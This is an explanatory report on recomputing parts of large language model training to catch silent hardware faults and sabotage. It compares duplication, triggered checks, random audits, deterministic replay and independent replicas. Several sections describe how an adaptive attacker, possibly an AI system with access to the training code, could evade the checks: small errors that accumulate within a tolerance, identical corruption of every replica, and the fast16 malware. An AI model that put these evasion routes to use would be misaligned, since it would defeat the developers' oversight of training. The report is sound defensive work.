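# Recomputing AI training to catch sabotage: what full duplication, selective checks and random audits cost and detect

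## What is recomputed in a training run, and how the cost is counted

Training a large language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, in many thousands of small updates. Thousands of chips share the arithmetic for weeks or months and produce far too many intermediate results for people to inspect. If a chip returns a wrong number, whether by accident or through sabotage, training usually continues. The most direct remedy is recomputation, which means repeating some or all of the work from the same inputs and checking whether the results agree. Repeating everything doubles the arithmetic of a very expensive run, while repeating only part of it can miss corruption in the rest.

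Engineers developed most of the known techniques to deal with faulty hardware rather than sabotage, and nearly all the measurements come from that work. Knowing what happens in a single training step helps explain how the two problems differ.

### One training step

A step is one update of the model's weights, computed from one batch of training data. The worked figures throughout assume an imaginary reference run of 100,000 steps on 10,000 chips. The chips form 64 data-parallel groups of about 156 chips. Each group holds one copy of the model and processes one share of each batch.

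Real runs come close to this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its 405-billion-parameter model, lists a configuration of 8,192 chips in 64 groups. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports a three-month job on 9,600 chips. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) chose 100,000 steps as a realistic schedule in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Duration estimates use 20 seconds per step, the average that Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) give for Meta's much larger clusters in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. At that rate, the reference run lasts about 23 days and uses 5.6 million chip-hours.

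Each step starts with data loading. Every group receives its own share of the batch, which in the Llama 3 configuration was 32 sequences of 8,192 tokens (word fragments). Any later check requires knowing exactly which text each group received. In Salpekar and colleagues' system, the program saves its position in the data at every step.

In the forward pass, the group runs its text through the model and computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each next token. One chip cannot hold a model of this size, so the chips in a group divide it. Some split a single layer's matrices (tensor parallelism), while others hold successive blocks of layers and pass results from one block to the next (pipeline parallelism). The backward pass then works back from the loss through the layers to compute the gradient, a list with one number per weight that measures how the loss would change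 if that weight changed.

Up to this point the 64 groups have worked separately, and because they read different text they hold 64 different gradients. Now they exchange them over the network, and every group ends up with the same average. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, applies that average. In its simplest form:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₆₄) / 64

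Here g₁ to g₆₄ are the groups' gradients and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the update. All 64 copies of the model apply the same update, so they stay identical. The chips also periodically save a checkpoint (every 100 steps in Meta's system) so that training can restart from that point. It contains the weights, the optimizer's internal state and the position in the data.

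Suppose group 17 returns g₁₇ + e instead of g₁₇. The average shifts by e/64, and the weights in all 64 copies shift by ηe/64. Dividing by 64 shrinks the error but doesn't limit how large it can be. The bigger problem for the defender is that all the copies shift by the same amount, so they still match when compared after the step. Altenbernd and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal that compared checksums of the weights across copies. Such a comparison catches a copy that drifts away from the others, but misses an error that was already in a gradient when the groups combined their gradients.

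A wrong gradient also affects later steps. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. With the settings Altenbernd and colleagues used, one wrong gradient's contribution to the first average halves about every seven steps, and its contribution to the second halves about every 690. The wrong gradient also changes the weights, and every later gradient is computed from the changed weights.

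So a checker has to look at what a group produced before the groups combined their results. The natural unit to recompute is one group's share of one step, and the reference run contains 6.4 million of these. The averaging and the optimizer update also need checking because errors can enter there, though they take far less arithmetic than the two passes.

Recomputation tests only whether the chips did the specified work. If an attacker has altered the training text and the checker reads the same altered text, the two results will agree, so recomputation will not reveal the change.

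### Faulty chips and deliberate attackers

Many hardware faults are easy to notice because the program crashes or the machine raises an error. Silent data corruption is harder to notice because the hardware gives a wrong result without an error signal. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists radiation, design or manufacturing defects, and gradual wear among the causes. Error-correcting codes protect numbers in memory but not against mistakes in the arithmetic itself. The corruption can affect very few numbers. In one case at Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced the problem to 32 consecutive weights, out of 2 trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

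The first public figures on the frequency of silent data corruption are in the same range as production data from 2026. Meta attributed six interruptions, 1.4% of the total, to silent data corruption during 54 days of Llama 3 training on up to 16,000 chips. Google, in *Gemini* (2023), expected such an event to affect training every week or two. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, counted 18 incidents in 35 million chip-hours of production, or one every eight days on 10,000 chips. At that rate the reference run would have about three incidents.

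These counts include only what somebody noticed, so the true rate is higher by an unknown amount. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that around 1,000 per million chips in Google's fleet cause silent corruption, which would mean ten such chips in the reference run. The two estimates need not conflict, since a defective chip may err very rarely. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed their defective chips, some chips failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

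None of this is an estimate of the chance of sabotage, and defences designed for hardware faults look stronger than they would against sabotage because of how faults behave. Faults tend to recur on the same machine. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption to seven hosts. Faults also tend to be small. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired 15 machines that had failed Amazon-style fleet tests with healthy ones and found irregular bursts of errors. At the worst step on the worst machine, the error was about 5% of the gradient's length. A defective circuit also keeps making errors whether or not anyone has started checking it.

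An adaptive attacker knows the checking scheme and its past results, and uses them to decide when and how much to corrupt the computation. This could be a dishonest employee, an intruder, or an AI system with access to the training code. Such an attacker need not stick to one machine or to errors of a typical size, and can change the attack when the checks change. A check's success at catching faulty chips is therefore weak evidence that it will catch sabotage. Figures for a check's computing time carry over much better, because repeating a matrix multiplication takes the same time whatever went wrong in the first one.

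Recomputation schemes fall into three families. Full duplication performs every operation twice and compares the results (dual modular redundancy, DMR), or three times and takes the majority result (triple modular redundancy, TMR). Triggered checks repeat a piece of work when a measurement looks abnormal, such as when the loss jumps. Random audits repeat pieces of work chosen at random, regardless of their results, and the audit rate q is the probability that a given piece is chosen.

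### Four kinds of cost

"Overhead" in this literature can mean several things, and a scheme can have low overhead in one sense and high overhead in another. The simplest to calculate is extra arithmetic, the repeated operations as a share of the original ones, because it follows from the design and requires no experiment. It is 100% for DMR, 200% for TMR, and 1% for a random audit at q = 1%.

Throughput overhead is the percentage fall in useful training tokens per second on the same hardware, and it has to be measured by experiment. A run with a throughput overhead of 20% takes 25% longer, since 1/(1 − 0.20) = 1.25, which adds nearly six days to the reference run.

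Doing every operation twice less than doubles the time a training step takes, because chips spend much of the step waiting for data from other chips. If a chip calculates for 8 seconds of a 20-second step and waits for the other 12, repeating every operation adds 8 seconds, or less if the chip does some of the repeats while it would otherwise be idle.

| The 20-second step before checking | Step time with all arithmetic doubled | Throughput overhead |
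|---|---|---|
| 20 s calculating, no waiting | 40 s | 50% |
| 8 s calculating, 12 s waiting, repeats all lengthen the step | 28 s | 29% |
| 8 s calculating, 12 s waiting, 5 s of repeats fit into the waits | 23 s | 13% |

If a chip spends a fraction c of each step calculating, and a fraction h of the repeated work fits into waiting time, the overhead is 1 − 1/(1 + c(1 − h)).

How long chips wait depends heavily on the run. Pipeline parallelism always causes some waiting, because the last chips in the line have nothing to do until the first results reach them. Meta's formula for this idle share is (P − 1)/(V × M), where P is the number of chips in the line, V the number of layer blocks on each, and M the number of pieces into which the group cuts its share of the batch. With 16 chips, two blocks each and 32 pieces, that gives 15/64, or about 23% of the calculating time. *PipeFill* reports that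 such gaps often take up 15–30% of a job's chip time, and sometimes over 60%. In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the time chips spent either communicating or waiting, which was about 68% of the step with one model and 77% with another.

Those last figures are probably too generous for the reference run, since they come from experiments on small clusters. The Llama 3 configuration with 64 groups achieved 43% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate. A chip cannot exceed its peak, so those chips must have been calculating for at least 43% of the time. With c = 0.43 and h = 0, the formula gives an overhead of 30%. Plain duplication, with no repeats run during the waits, would thus have reduced that run's throughput by between 30% and 50%.

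A defender can also run the checks on separate hardware, which cuts throughput overhead to nearly zero but adds the cost of more chips. The smallest useful purchase is one more group of about 156 chips, enough to hold a copy of the model. Running continuously at normal speed, that group could repeat 1/64 of the run, or 1.6%, for 1.6% more chips, not counting the work of supplying it with the right weights. Large operators already keep some spare machines. Google kept hot standbys for its first Gemini models and scanned idle machines for silent corruption, and *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact On Large Training Jobs* gives formulas for how many spares to reserve. But a spare that is busy with an audit may be unavailable when a training chip fails, so using spares for audits should still be counted as a cost.

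Rollback adds lost time only when the defender finds an error. Training then returns to a checkpoint from before the error and repeats the later steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, an error found immediately wastes 50 steps on average, or about 17 minutes. Restarting adds to that, and Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart could take ten minutes at 100,000 chips. Finding the error 5,000 steps late would waste more than a day of training. Sabotage makes the loss larger because the corrupted step that was caught may not be the first, so the defender has to return to a checkpoint it has some independent reason to trust.

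Finding the source of a fault can take more work than redoing the affected steps. For a fault that shows up about once in 100 steps, Zheng and colleagues estimate that retraining takes 0.11% of a full run and debugging takes 2.9%. Some repetition is normal even without sabotage. In Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) run, about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks for model debugging.

*Gemini* reports a goodput of 97%, where goodput is the time spent computing useful new steps divided by the elapsed time. This popular measure is misleading for comparing checking schemes because restarts and rollbacks lower it but slower steps do not. If duplication stretched every step from 20 seconds to 28, goodput could stay at 97% while throughput fell by 29%, so the comparison has to use tokens per second.

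## Exact reproducibility: when two correct runs give the same bits

A checker can replay group 17's share of a step and compare the resulting g₁₇ with the original. With ordinary software settings, a mismatch proves little, because two working chips running the same program on the same data often return slightly different numbers. The checker needs bitwise determinism, meaning that two correct runs of the same step give identical bits, so that even a single differing bit shows that something went wrong.

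Even deterministic training uses random choices, such as the order of the data and, in some models, which parts of the network to switch off at each step. A computer generates these choices from a starting number, the seed, so a replay with the same seed makes the same choices. The results of addition are harder to reproduce exactly.

### Why the order of addition matters

Chips store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example with three numbers in 32-bit arithmetic:

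(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the first sum rounds back to 10⁸ and the small number is lost. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first and the small one remains. Both calculations follow the rules of the arithmetic and give the same answer every time, but their results differ because they add the numbers in a different order.

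In training, the order of addition can change inside a single chip, mainly in the attention operation, which relates each word to the others in the text. During attention's backward pass, many processors on the chip compute parts of the same gradient entry, and each adds its part as soon as it finishes. Qiang and colleagues ran an identical backward pass ten times. With the kind of attention language models use, the largest deviation in the gradient averaged 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, compared with zero when the order of addition was fixed.

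Software also chooses between kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation on a chip. A library may hold many matrix multiplication kernels that split the same sum differently, and it picks one by the size of the matrices or by timing several and keeping the fastest. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that two such kernels are mathematically equivalent but may produce different bits. A driver update can also change the result, because the driver sometimes produces the final machine code when the program loads.

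The network adds another source of variation when the 64 groups combine their gradients. NVIDIA's communication library can pass partial sums around a ring or up a tree, over a varying number of parallel channels. It also adapts to which links are working, so the order of addition may change mid-run if a network card fails. Zheng and colleagues ran one training configuration on five network layouts and found that the layout alone shifted the loss noticeably.

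Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Tokens from several chips can go into the same memory buffer, where their positions depend on when they arrive, so arrival times also affect the order of later sums. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, solved this by working out the token order in advance and giving each sender separate buffer space, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

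### What ByteDance fixes in production

ByteDance controls all of these sources during its production training. Zheng and colleagues describe the settings because their system for finding defective chips by replay, SDCHunter, depends on them.

The engineers switch on every deterministic option in the training framework and switch off the routine that times kernels and keeps the fastest. They lock the configuration of each matrix multiplication, make competing additions run one at a time where necessary, and assign rows of data to processors by a fixed map. They also rewrite kernels whose results still depend on timing, including those for mixture-of-experts routing. They fix the network's summing algorithm and number of channels, regardless of the state of the links. SDCHunter also records the order of messages so that a replay can follow it.

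A defender has to adopt such settings before training starts. If the original run added numbers in whatever order the processors finished, a later replay in a fixed order will not match it. The defender also has to keep the library and driver versions, kernel choices and network settings, along with the weights, data and seeds.

Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training cut debugging time by 70% and changed step time by less than 0.01%. On the reference run, 0.01% is about three minutes. They do not break down the step-time figure by operation, so it is hard to know how far it applies to other software.

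In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe another ByteDance system and seem to contradict this by calling full-stack determinism too burdensome for production. Much of the disagreement is about scope, because they mean controlling thread scheduling and third-party code across mixed generations of chips and changing software. They do fix seeds, data order, library kernels and the order of network sums, which overlaps heavily with the SDCHunter settings. They leave custom kernels unchanged and treat any that give timing-dependent results as faulty.

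That policy suits a defender against sabotage, but it requires preparation. Zhou and colleagues traced one fault to a timing error in a widely used kernel, which occasionally corrupted a few rows of a gradient. A fault like that would trigger alarms with no attacker present, and staff who see frequent false alarms may start to ignore real ones. When engineers first apply OpGuard to a new model, it also typically finds 2 to 10 harmless differences, such as unused padding at the end of an array, and they add a rule to ignore each one. A defender against sabotage needs to review every such rule, because it removes something from the comparison.

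### Why other measurements find a higher price

Most published measurements of how much determinism slows training cover single operations, and the largest slowdown is in attention's backward pass. FlashAttention-3, a widely used set of attention kernels, has a deterministic mode that makes processors wait so that they add their results in a fixed order. Qiang and colleagues found that this mode reduced the backward pass's throughput by up to 37.9%. In *FoldAttention*, Achanta (2026) found that the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and its successor took 24% and 19% longer than the normal modes.

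How much a slower operation lengthens a whole step depends on its share of the step's time. If attention's backward pass takes 10% of a step, making it 24% longer lengthens the step by 2.4%, or about 13 hours over the reference run. To keep the step's slowdown under 0.01%, the same operation could slow down by no more than 0.1%. ByteDance must therefore have used much faster kernels than the standard deterministic mode, or done the extra work while the chips would otherwise have been waiting.

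There is some evidence that better kernels can make deterministic training faster. Qiang and colleagues, two of whom work at ByteDance, rearranged the work so that processors add to different parts of the gradient at the same time and seldom have to wait for each other. This made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. Whole transformer blocks, the repeated units of a language model, ran about 5% faster on average, which they say matches their experience on thousands of chips. The older deterministic mode had therefore probably slowed ByteDance's training by several percent.

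Achanta removed the need to add numbers in a fixed order. Before adding, the processors all work out the same upper bound on the sum and use it to set a common scale. Each processor then rounds its contribution to a whole number on that scale. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so every order gives the same total and no processor has to wait its turn. The step time for training a 1-billion-parameter model was within 0.5% of that with ordinary kernels, and three separate runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights. Achanta used a single chip, so the result does not cover sums computed across a network.

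Some of the larger reported slowdowns are for a stricter property called batch invariance, which requires that the result for one piece of text not depend on what other text the chip processes alongside it. Yang and colleagues cite a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed. Replaying an ordinary training step doesn't require batch invariance, because the replay uses the same batch. Qiang and colleagues add that large training batches usually keep a chip busy without splitting any one sum between processors, so forbidding such splits slows training only slightly.

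Reinforcement learning is different because the model learns from text it generates, and a checker may want to regenerate one answer without reproducing everything else the chip was doing. *Detent* (2026) reports bit-for-bit replay of such text for models of up to 70 billion parameters, even in different batches. In its serving tests, the time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes already built into the software.

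### Replaying on fewer chips

A defender without a second full cluster might try to repeat a suspicious stretch of training on a smaller one. Zheng and colleagues compared a healthy 64-chip run with two others, one on 64 chips with a known defect and one on 128 healthy chips. Changing the number of chips moved the loss more than the defect did, so a checker comparing the losses could not have told the two apart. The number of chips affects the loss because training software divides the model differently and combines different operations into single kernels at different cluster sizes, and each change alters the order of many sums.

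A checker can avoid this problem by reducing only the number of data-parallel groups and keeping the layout inside each group, as SDCHunter does. In the reference run, the checker can rebuild one group of about 156 chips, divide the model among them as before, and supply the original weights and text. Because g₁₇ does not depend on the other 63 groups, the replay should reproduce it exactly. Checking the averaging requires all 64 gradients, added in the original order.

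Zhou and colleagues found another limit of smaller replays. A failure on 1,024 machines did not recur on 512 because the smaller set happened to exclude the faulty machine. This is a problem for an engineer who needs to reproduce the fault, but not for a checker who saved a fingerprint of the original result. A correct replay will not match that fingerprint, so the checker can detect the error without reproducing it. An attacker therefore gains nothing by ceasing to interfere once the replay begins.

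### Reproducing results on different types of chip

Running the second copy on a different type of chip can guard against faults that two identical chips share, but exact agreement then takes much more work. Chip types differ in memory and number of processors, so their libraries split the same sum differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that results could be repeated exactly on one type of NVIDIA chip, but that the trained models diverged across three types, even with identical seeds, identical software versions and the deterministic options turned on.

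This work belongs to verifiable training, a field that assumes whoever runs the training may cheat. A client pays a trainer, and an independent auditor can repeat the run. The trainer and auditor both store fingerprints of the weights at intervals. If their final fingerprints differ, they do a binary search through the earlier ones to find where the runs first diverged. If their chips gave different results for the same computation, the fingerprints would differ even when the trainer was honest, and the search would end in a false accusation.

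Srivastava and colleagues remove those differences by computing in 64-bit precision and rounding each intermediate result to 32 bits. The rounding usually eliminates small discrepancies between chips. Occasionally two chips' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices. Every pairing of the three chip types then produced identical models. The method took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

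The log's size is a bigger obstacle at scale. The log took about 20 megabytes per step for a 117-million-parameter model with 512 tokens per batch. If it grew in proportion to the tokens, Llama 3's batch size of 16.8 million tokens would produce roughly 650 gigabytes per step even for that small model. The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom, because the auditor copies the trainer's rounding choices. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is too small to insert a chosen backdoor, since only 20 to 25 values per step needed correction on average, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

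*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead makes every chip add in the same order. Its library, RepOps, computes different entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds up the terms of each entry in sequence. With RepOps, training a 1-billion-parameter model took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre chip, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic on one chip. Production runs mostly use faster 16-bit arithmetic, so the slowdown compared with a normal production run would probably be larger.

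Verde combines this library with a procedure for settling disputes. Two or more providers train the same model. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds the first training step on which they disagree, then the first operation within that step, and repeats only that operation. The procedure gives the right result as long as at least one provider is honest. If the providers keep 20 checkpoints at each stage of the search, they repeat less than 6% of the run to settle a dispute, in addition to training the model at least twice. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation would avoid the second run, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they require at least 10,000 times the original computation.

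The table converts the main timings into throughput overhead. None includes the cost of the replay itself.

| What the method reproduces exactly | Tested on | Throughput overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Production training on one type of chip (Zheng and colleagues) | ByteDance's production system | under 0.01% |
| Training with order-free attention sums (Achanta) | 1-billion-parameter model, one chip | within 0.5% |
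| Training across chip types, with logged rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | Models of 23 and 117 million parameters | 17–29% for the trainer |
| Training across chip types, with a fixed order of addition (Arun and colleagues) | 1-billion-parameter model, one chip | 40% (A100) to 79% (T4) |

These costs also apply when checking for sabotage, but the two cross-chip methods do not yet handle training spread over many chips. Both papers leave that to future work.

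### Comparing within a tolerance

The cheaper alternative is to accept small differences. A checker could pass a replayed gradient g′ if its distance from the original g is at most a fraction τ of the original's length:

‖g′ − g‖ ≤ τ‖g‖

This works with ordinary fast kernels and across chip types. Many accidental faults would still fail the test, such as the worst one Ma and colleagues measured, which caused an error of about 5% of the gradient's length. Others would pass, such as the matrix-multiplication errors smaller than 10⁻³ made by one of ByteDance's defective chips.

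No single tolerance suits every operation. Zhou and colleagues note that a difference of 10⁻⁴ may be harmless in a model's raw output scores but serious in a normalization constant. When they ran OpGuard on 20 production bugs without the determinism settings, it found the exact location of 10 bugs at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and 7 at 10⁻³. Comparing only the loss is an even weaker check. When Zheng and colleagues altered 10% of the values in a model's arrays by up to 10%, the loss at first changed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

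Against an adaptive attacker, the larger problem is that errors accumulate, because an error of length up to τ‖g‖ can pass at every step. Rounding errors point in varying directions and partly cancel, so their total over T steps grows roughly with √T. An attacker can push in the same direction at every step, which makes the total grow with T. Over 100,000 steps, the attacker's total would be about 316 times the rounding total if the individual errors are the same size.

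This example assumes τ = 10⁻³, the simple update rule from the first section, and gradients of roughly constant length. If an attacker used the full allowance in all 64 groups at every step, the errors would add up to 100,000 × 10⁻³ = 100 ordinary updates, all in a direction of the attacker's choosing. In one group alone, the total would be about 1.6 updates. The totals would differ in a real run because AdamW rescales each weight's update separately, and the calculation does not show how much harm the errors would do. More checking would not help, because every step would pass even if the defender repeated the entire run.

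*TAO* (2025) limits how far the results of two runs may differ, with a separate limit for each type of operation based on both mathematical bounds on rounding error and differences measured in practice. It also narrows any dispute down to a single operation. This leaves an attacker much less room than one loose threshold for the whole gradient. But limits below the normal variation between honest runs would raise constant false alarms, and changes small enough to stay within the limits can still add up over many steps.

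Exact comparison sets the tolerance τ to zero. Even an error too small to matter in one step then fails the check, so an attacker cannot pass by spreading the damage across many small errors. The attack goes undetected only if the defender does not recompute the corrupted piece or the second copy contains the same error.

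## Whether the second run is independent of the first

An error that appears identically in both copies of a computation is a common-mode error. Exact comparison cannot detect it, because the two wrong results match bit for bit. The value of a second run therefore depends on what it shares with the first, such as the chip, the machine, the software or the staff in charge.

### What agreement proves

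When two runs give the same bits, the defender would like to conclude that the result is correct. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. Both runs used the inputs the defender specified, including the training text, the starting weights and the random seeds.
2. Both runs used the program and settings the defender specified.
3. If one run went wrong, the other did not go wrong in exactly the same way.

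If the computation is bitwise deterministic, there is only one correct result under premises 1 and 2. Two matching results must then both be correct, because they could only both be wrong if they had identical errors, which premise 3 rules out.

Premise 3 usually holds for accidental faults on separate machines. If 1 in 1,000 chips is defective, a second group of 156 chips has about a 14% chance of containing one. To cause a common-mode error, that chip would have to match an error in the first run, at the same step and in the same bits of a gradient with billions of entries. Even a single defective chip rarely makes the same error twice. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs that ByteDance engineers started from one checkpoint on the same faulty cluster. The loss spiked in at least six of them, and the later spikes came at different steps from the earlier ones. A software bug would typically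 have caused spikes at the same point each time.

Sabotage is different because an attacker who can change one copy may be able to make the same change to the other. Let r be the probability that both copies share the error. A defender who recomputes a fraction q of the work then catches a given corrupted piece with probability

q(1 − r)

At an audit rate of 1%, this gives 0.99% when r = 0.01 and 0.5% when r = 0.5. Repeating everything raises the two figures to 99% and 50%. These values of r are only illustrative because the hardware studies measure faults and not attackers.

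A high r can also cap the chance of detecting an attack. Suppose 1,000 pieces are corrupt, the audit rate is 1% and r = 0.5. If each piece had its own separate 50% chance of a shared error, the defender would catch at least one with a probability of 99.3%. But if r is instead the defender's probability that the attacker controls both copies, there is a 50% chance that every audit will pass, and the overall chance of detection cannot exceed 50% however much work the defender repeats. In that case, making the second copy more independent helps more than raising the audit rate.

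### Five places to run the second copy

| Where the second copy runs | Accidental faults it can expose | Compromises it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Same chip, a moment later | Faults that come and go | Tampering that affects only one of the two passes |
| Another chip in the same machine | Defects in one chip | Tampering with one chip |
| Another machine with the same software | Faults in one machine's processor, memory or network card | An intruder who controls one machine |
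| Another facility with separate administrators | Faults and configuration mistakes confined to one site | A dishonest administrator or malware at one site |
| Another chip design | Design flaws, and bugs in one maker's libraries | Tampering with one maker's chips, drivers or libraries |

The last row doesn't automatically include the protection of the row above it. Two chip designs in the same building still share administrators.

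Repeating work on the same chip, as Park and colleagues' SpareTrain does, needs the least equipment, but it works worst when the chip makes the same mistake every time. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated stuck-at faults, in which one point in a circuit stays at 0 or 1 whatever the input. In one example, a fault in the matrix-multiplication circuits of an NVIDIA H100 flipped the same bit throughout small patches of the result. A repeat that passes through the same circuit will contain the same error. Other defects cause errors only at certain voltages or clock frequencies, so a repeat may be correct.

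On a single chip, r depends on how often the chip fails. If the chip errs in a fraction p of replays, independently each time, r cannot exceed p. Repeating a run on the same chip is therefore least reliable when the chip fails every time, although other tests should find such chips most easily.

The settings that make replay exact can increase r. For example, with ByteDance's fixed map, a repeat on the same chip sends each row of data to the same processor as before. A defender could use a different map for the repeat, as long as the order of addition within each sum stays the same.

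*Cores that don't count* (2021) describes an extreme case at Google of an error that stayed hidden on its own chip. One processor core miscalculated AES, a standard encryption method, but its errors cancelled out when the same core decrypted data it had encrypted. Decrypting that encrypted data elsewhere produced gibberish.

A check on the same machine can still catch an error. According to *When a CPU Instruction Lies* (2026), engineers at the data-storage company Rubrik had spent months looking for the cause of occasional decryption failures when they made the program decrypt each key immediately after encrypting it. This decryption failed too, which ruled out the storage system and eventually led them to a processor instruction that sometimes flipped one bit. Three different encryption libraries gave errors on that machine, but a version that avoided the special encryption instructions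 did not. Another virtual machine with the same processor model also worked correctly. Changing the software helped only when the new version avoided the faulty circuit, but a different processor of the same model was independent enough.

Repeating the computation on a second chip in the same machine avoids a defect in the first chip, but both chips depend on the same host processor, operating system and driver. Zheng and colleagues occasionally traced silent corruption to host processors. If the host prepares a batch of text incorrectly and sends it to both chips, their results will agree despite the error. An intruder who controls the operating system can tamper with both.

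### When every machine has the same error

SDCHunter, ByteDance's replay system, divides the data-parallel groups into two replicas on different machines, gives both the same data and compares fingerprints of their results. If the fingerprints differ, the system runs a third replica on spare healthy machines to find out which of the two is wrong.

This method relies on Zheng and colleagues' assumption that at least one replica is healthy during each diagnosis. They acknowledge that consensus cannot resolve the problem when every replica has the same corruption, in which case engineers fall back on known-good machines and the chip maker's diagnostics. Zheng and colleagues consider this unlikely because defective chips are rare and fail independently.

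That reasoning doesn't apply to sabotage, because the replicas run the same libraries and training code, and an attacker who changes either can corrupt all of them at once. The fallback is also limited, because if the replicas match, engineers would keep investigating only if the original anomaly still worried them. Standard hardware tools found only 30% of the defective chips in Zheng and colleagues' evaluation, and they would be unlikely to reveal a change to the training code because they test the hardware.

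The Verde procedure has a similar limit, even though Arun and colleagues designed it for dishonest participants. If all the providers return the same wrong output, the referee has no dispute to settle.

### The fast16 case

Attackers have tried to defeat recomputation in this way before, though in engineering software rather than AI training. *fast16*, which the security company SentinelOne published in April 2026, describes malware with core components dating from 2005. The malware altered high-precision calculation programs as the computer loaded them, so that they produced wrong results, and it copied itself to other machines on the same network. SentinelOne concludes that the attackers wanted calculations across an entire facility to be wrong in equivalent ways. An engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's computer could have got the same wrong answer and taken it as confirmation.

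A follow-up analysis, Symantec's *Fast16*, confirmed that two of the targeted programs were LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as crashes and explosions. Symantec found that the malware acted only during full-scale simulations of explosions, and concluded that the attackers were targeting nuclear weapons research. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a journalist's account, reports that the target was probably in Iran. Because the malware was selective, a routine test calculation on an infected machine would probably have given the right answer. Repeating the real calculation on a clean machine would have been a much better check.

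SentinelOne makes the same point about a separate system, but adds that the malware would also reach other machines that shared the network and its security arrangements. The first three kinds of second copy in the table would probably have failed. A separate facility would have had a better chance, because the attackers built fast16 to stay inside the target's network.

Using a different version of the software seems to have given only temporary protection. Symantec found code tailored to up to ten builds of the simulation programs. In one case, the attackers appear to have added code for an older version after code for a newer one. Symantec suggests, based on this order, that the users may have gone back to the older version when they saw strange results, and that the attackers then targeted it too. How the users actually reacted is unknown. Experts might have noticed something wrong, because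 the malware changed some outputs without changing others that depended on them.

It could be easier to corrupt every machine in the same way in a training cluster than in an office network. The cluster's machines normally get their software from a common source, so an attacker who can change that source doesn't need malware that spreads.

### What a separate facility needs

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the outside auditor be either a trusted third party, such as a non-profit organisation, or a competing provider of training services. Doing the second run at a distant site would add little independence if the same administrators could log in to both sites or if both sites installed updates from the same compromised server. The second site needs its own staff, accounts and network, and it should build its own copy of the software from source code that the defender has reviewed.

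The second site should also submit its fingerprint before it learns the first site's result. Otherwise, a dishonest or compromised auditor could copy the expected answer without doing the computation. The comparison should run on a system that neither site's administrators control, because someone who can edit the outcome could report a match even when the results differ.

Even then, both sites may use the same model of chip and the same libraries from its maker. A flaw or deliberate change in the chip or the libraries could affect both results.

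### Why different chip designs rarely match exactly

Healthy chips of different designs can disagree even on a very short sum. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give this example with inputs in 16-bit format:

65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 gives 0.0020, and its L40S gives 0.

The difference comes from tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. They add several products at once, and the rules for this vary between chip designs. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) models these rules for eleven chips, including how many products the circuit adds at once, how much precision it keeps and how it rounds the total. Some rules are hard to guess. On the older V100, two calculations with apparently identical products gave 2.25 and 2.25 + 2⁻²², because the circuit sometimes adds products before putting them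 into standard form.

A defender who uses two chips of the same design can compare their results exactly, but the chips may share a design flaw. Using different designs makes a shared flaw less likely, but with ordinary fast software the checker then has to accept results that match within a tolerance.

A defender could combine the two approaches by running most replays on the same chip design with exact comparison, and a few on another design with a tolerance. The exact replays would catch even tiny errors confined to one copy, and the replays on the other design would catch shared errors larger than the tolerance. Errors within the tolerance that are common to every chip of the first design would still go undetected.

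Another option is to imitate one chip's arithmetic on a different kind of processor. Badash and colleagues worked out the rules of NVIDIA's tensor cores by testing them with carefully chosen numbers. In one test, they chose inputs so that some of the products were very large but cancelled out, then repeated the calculation with those products set to zero. If the result stayed the same, the circuit must have added those products together before combining them with the rest. Other tests identified the rounding method and the precision of intermediate results.

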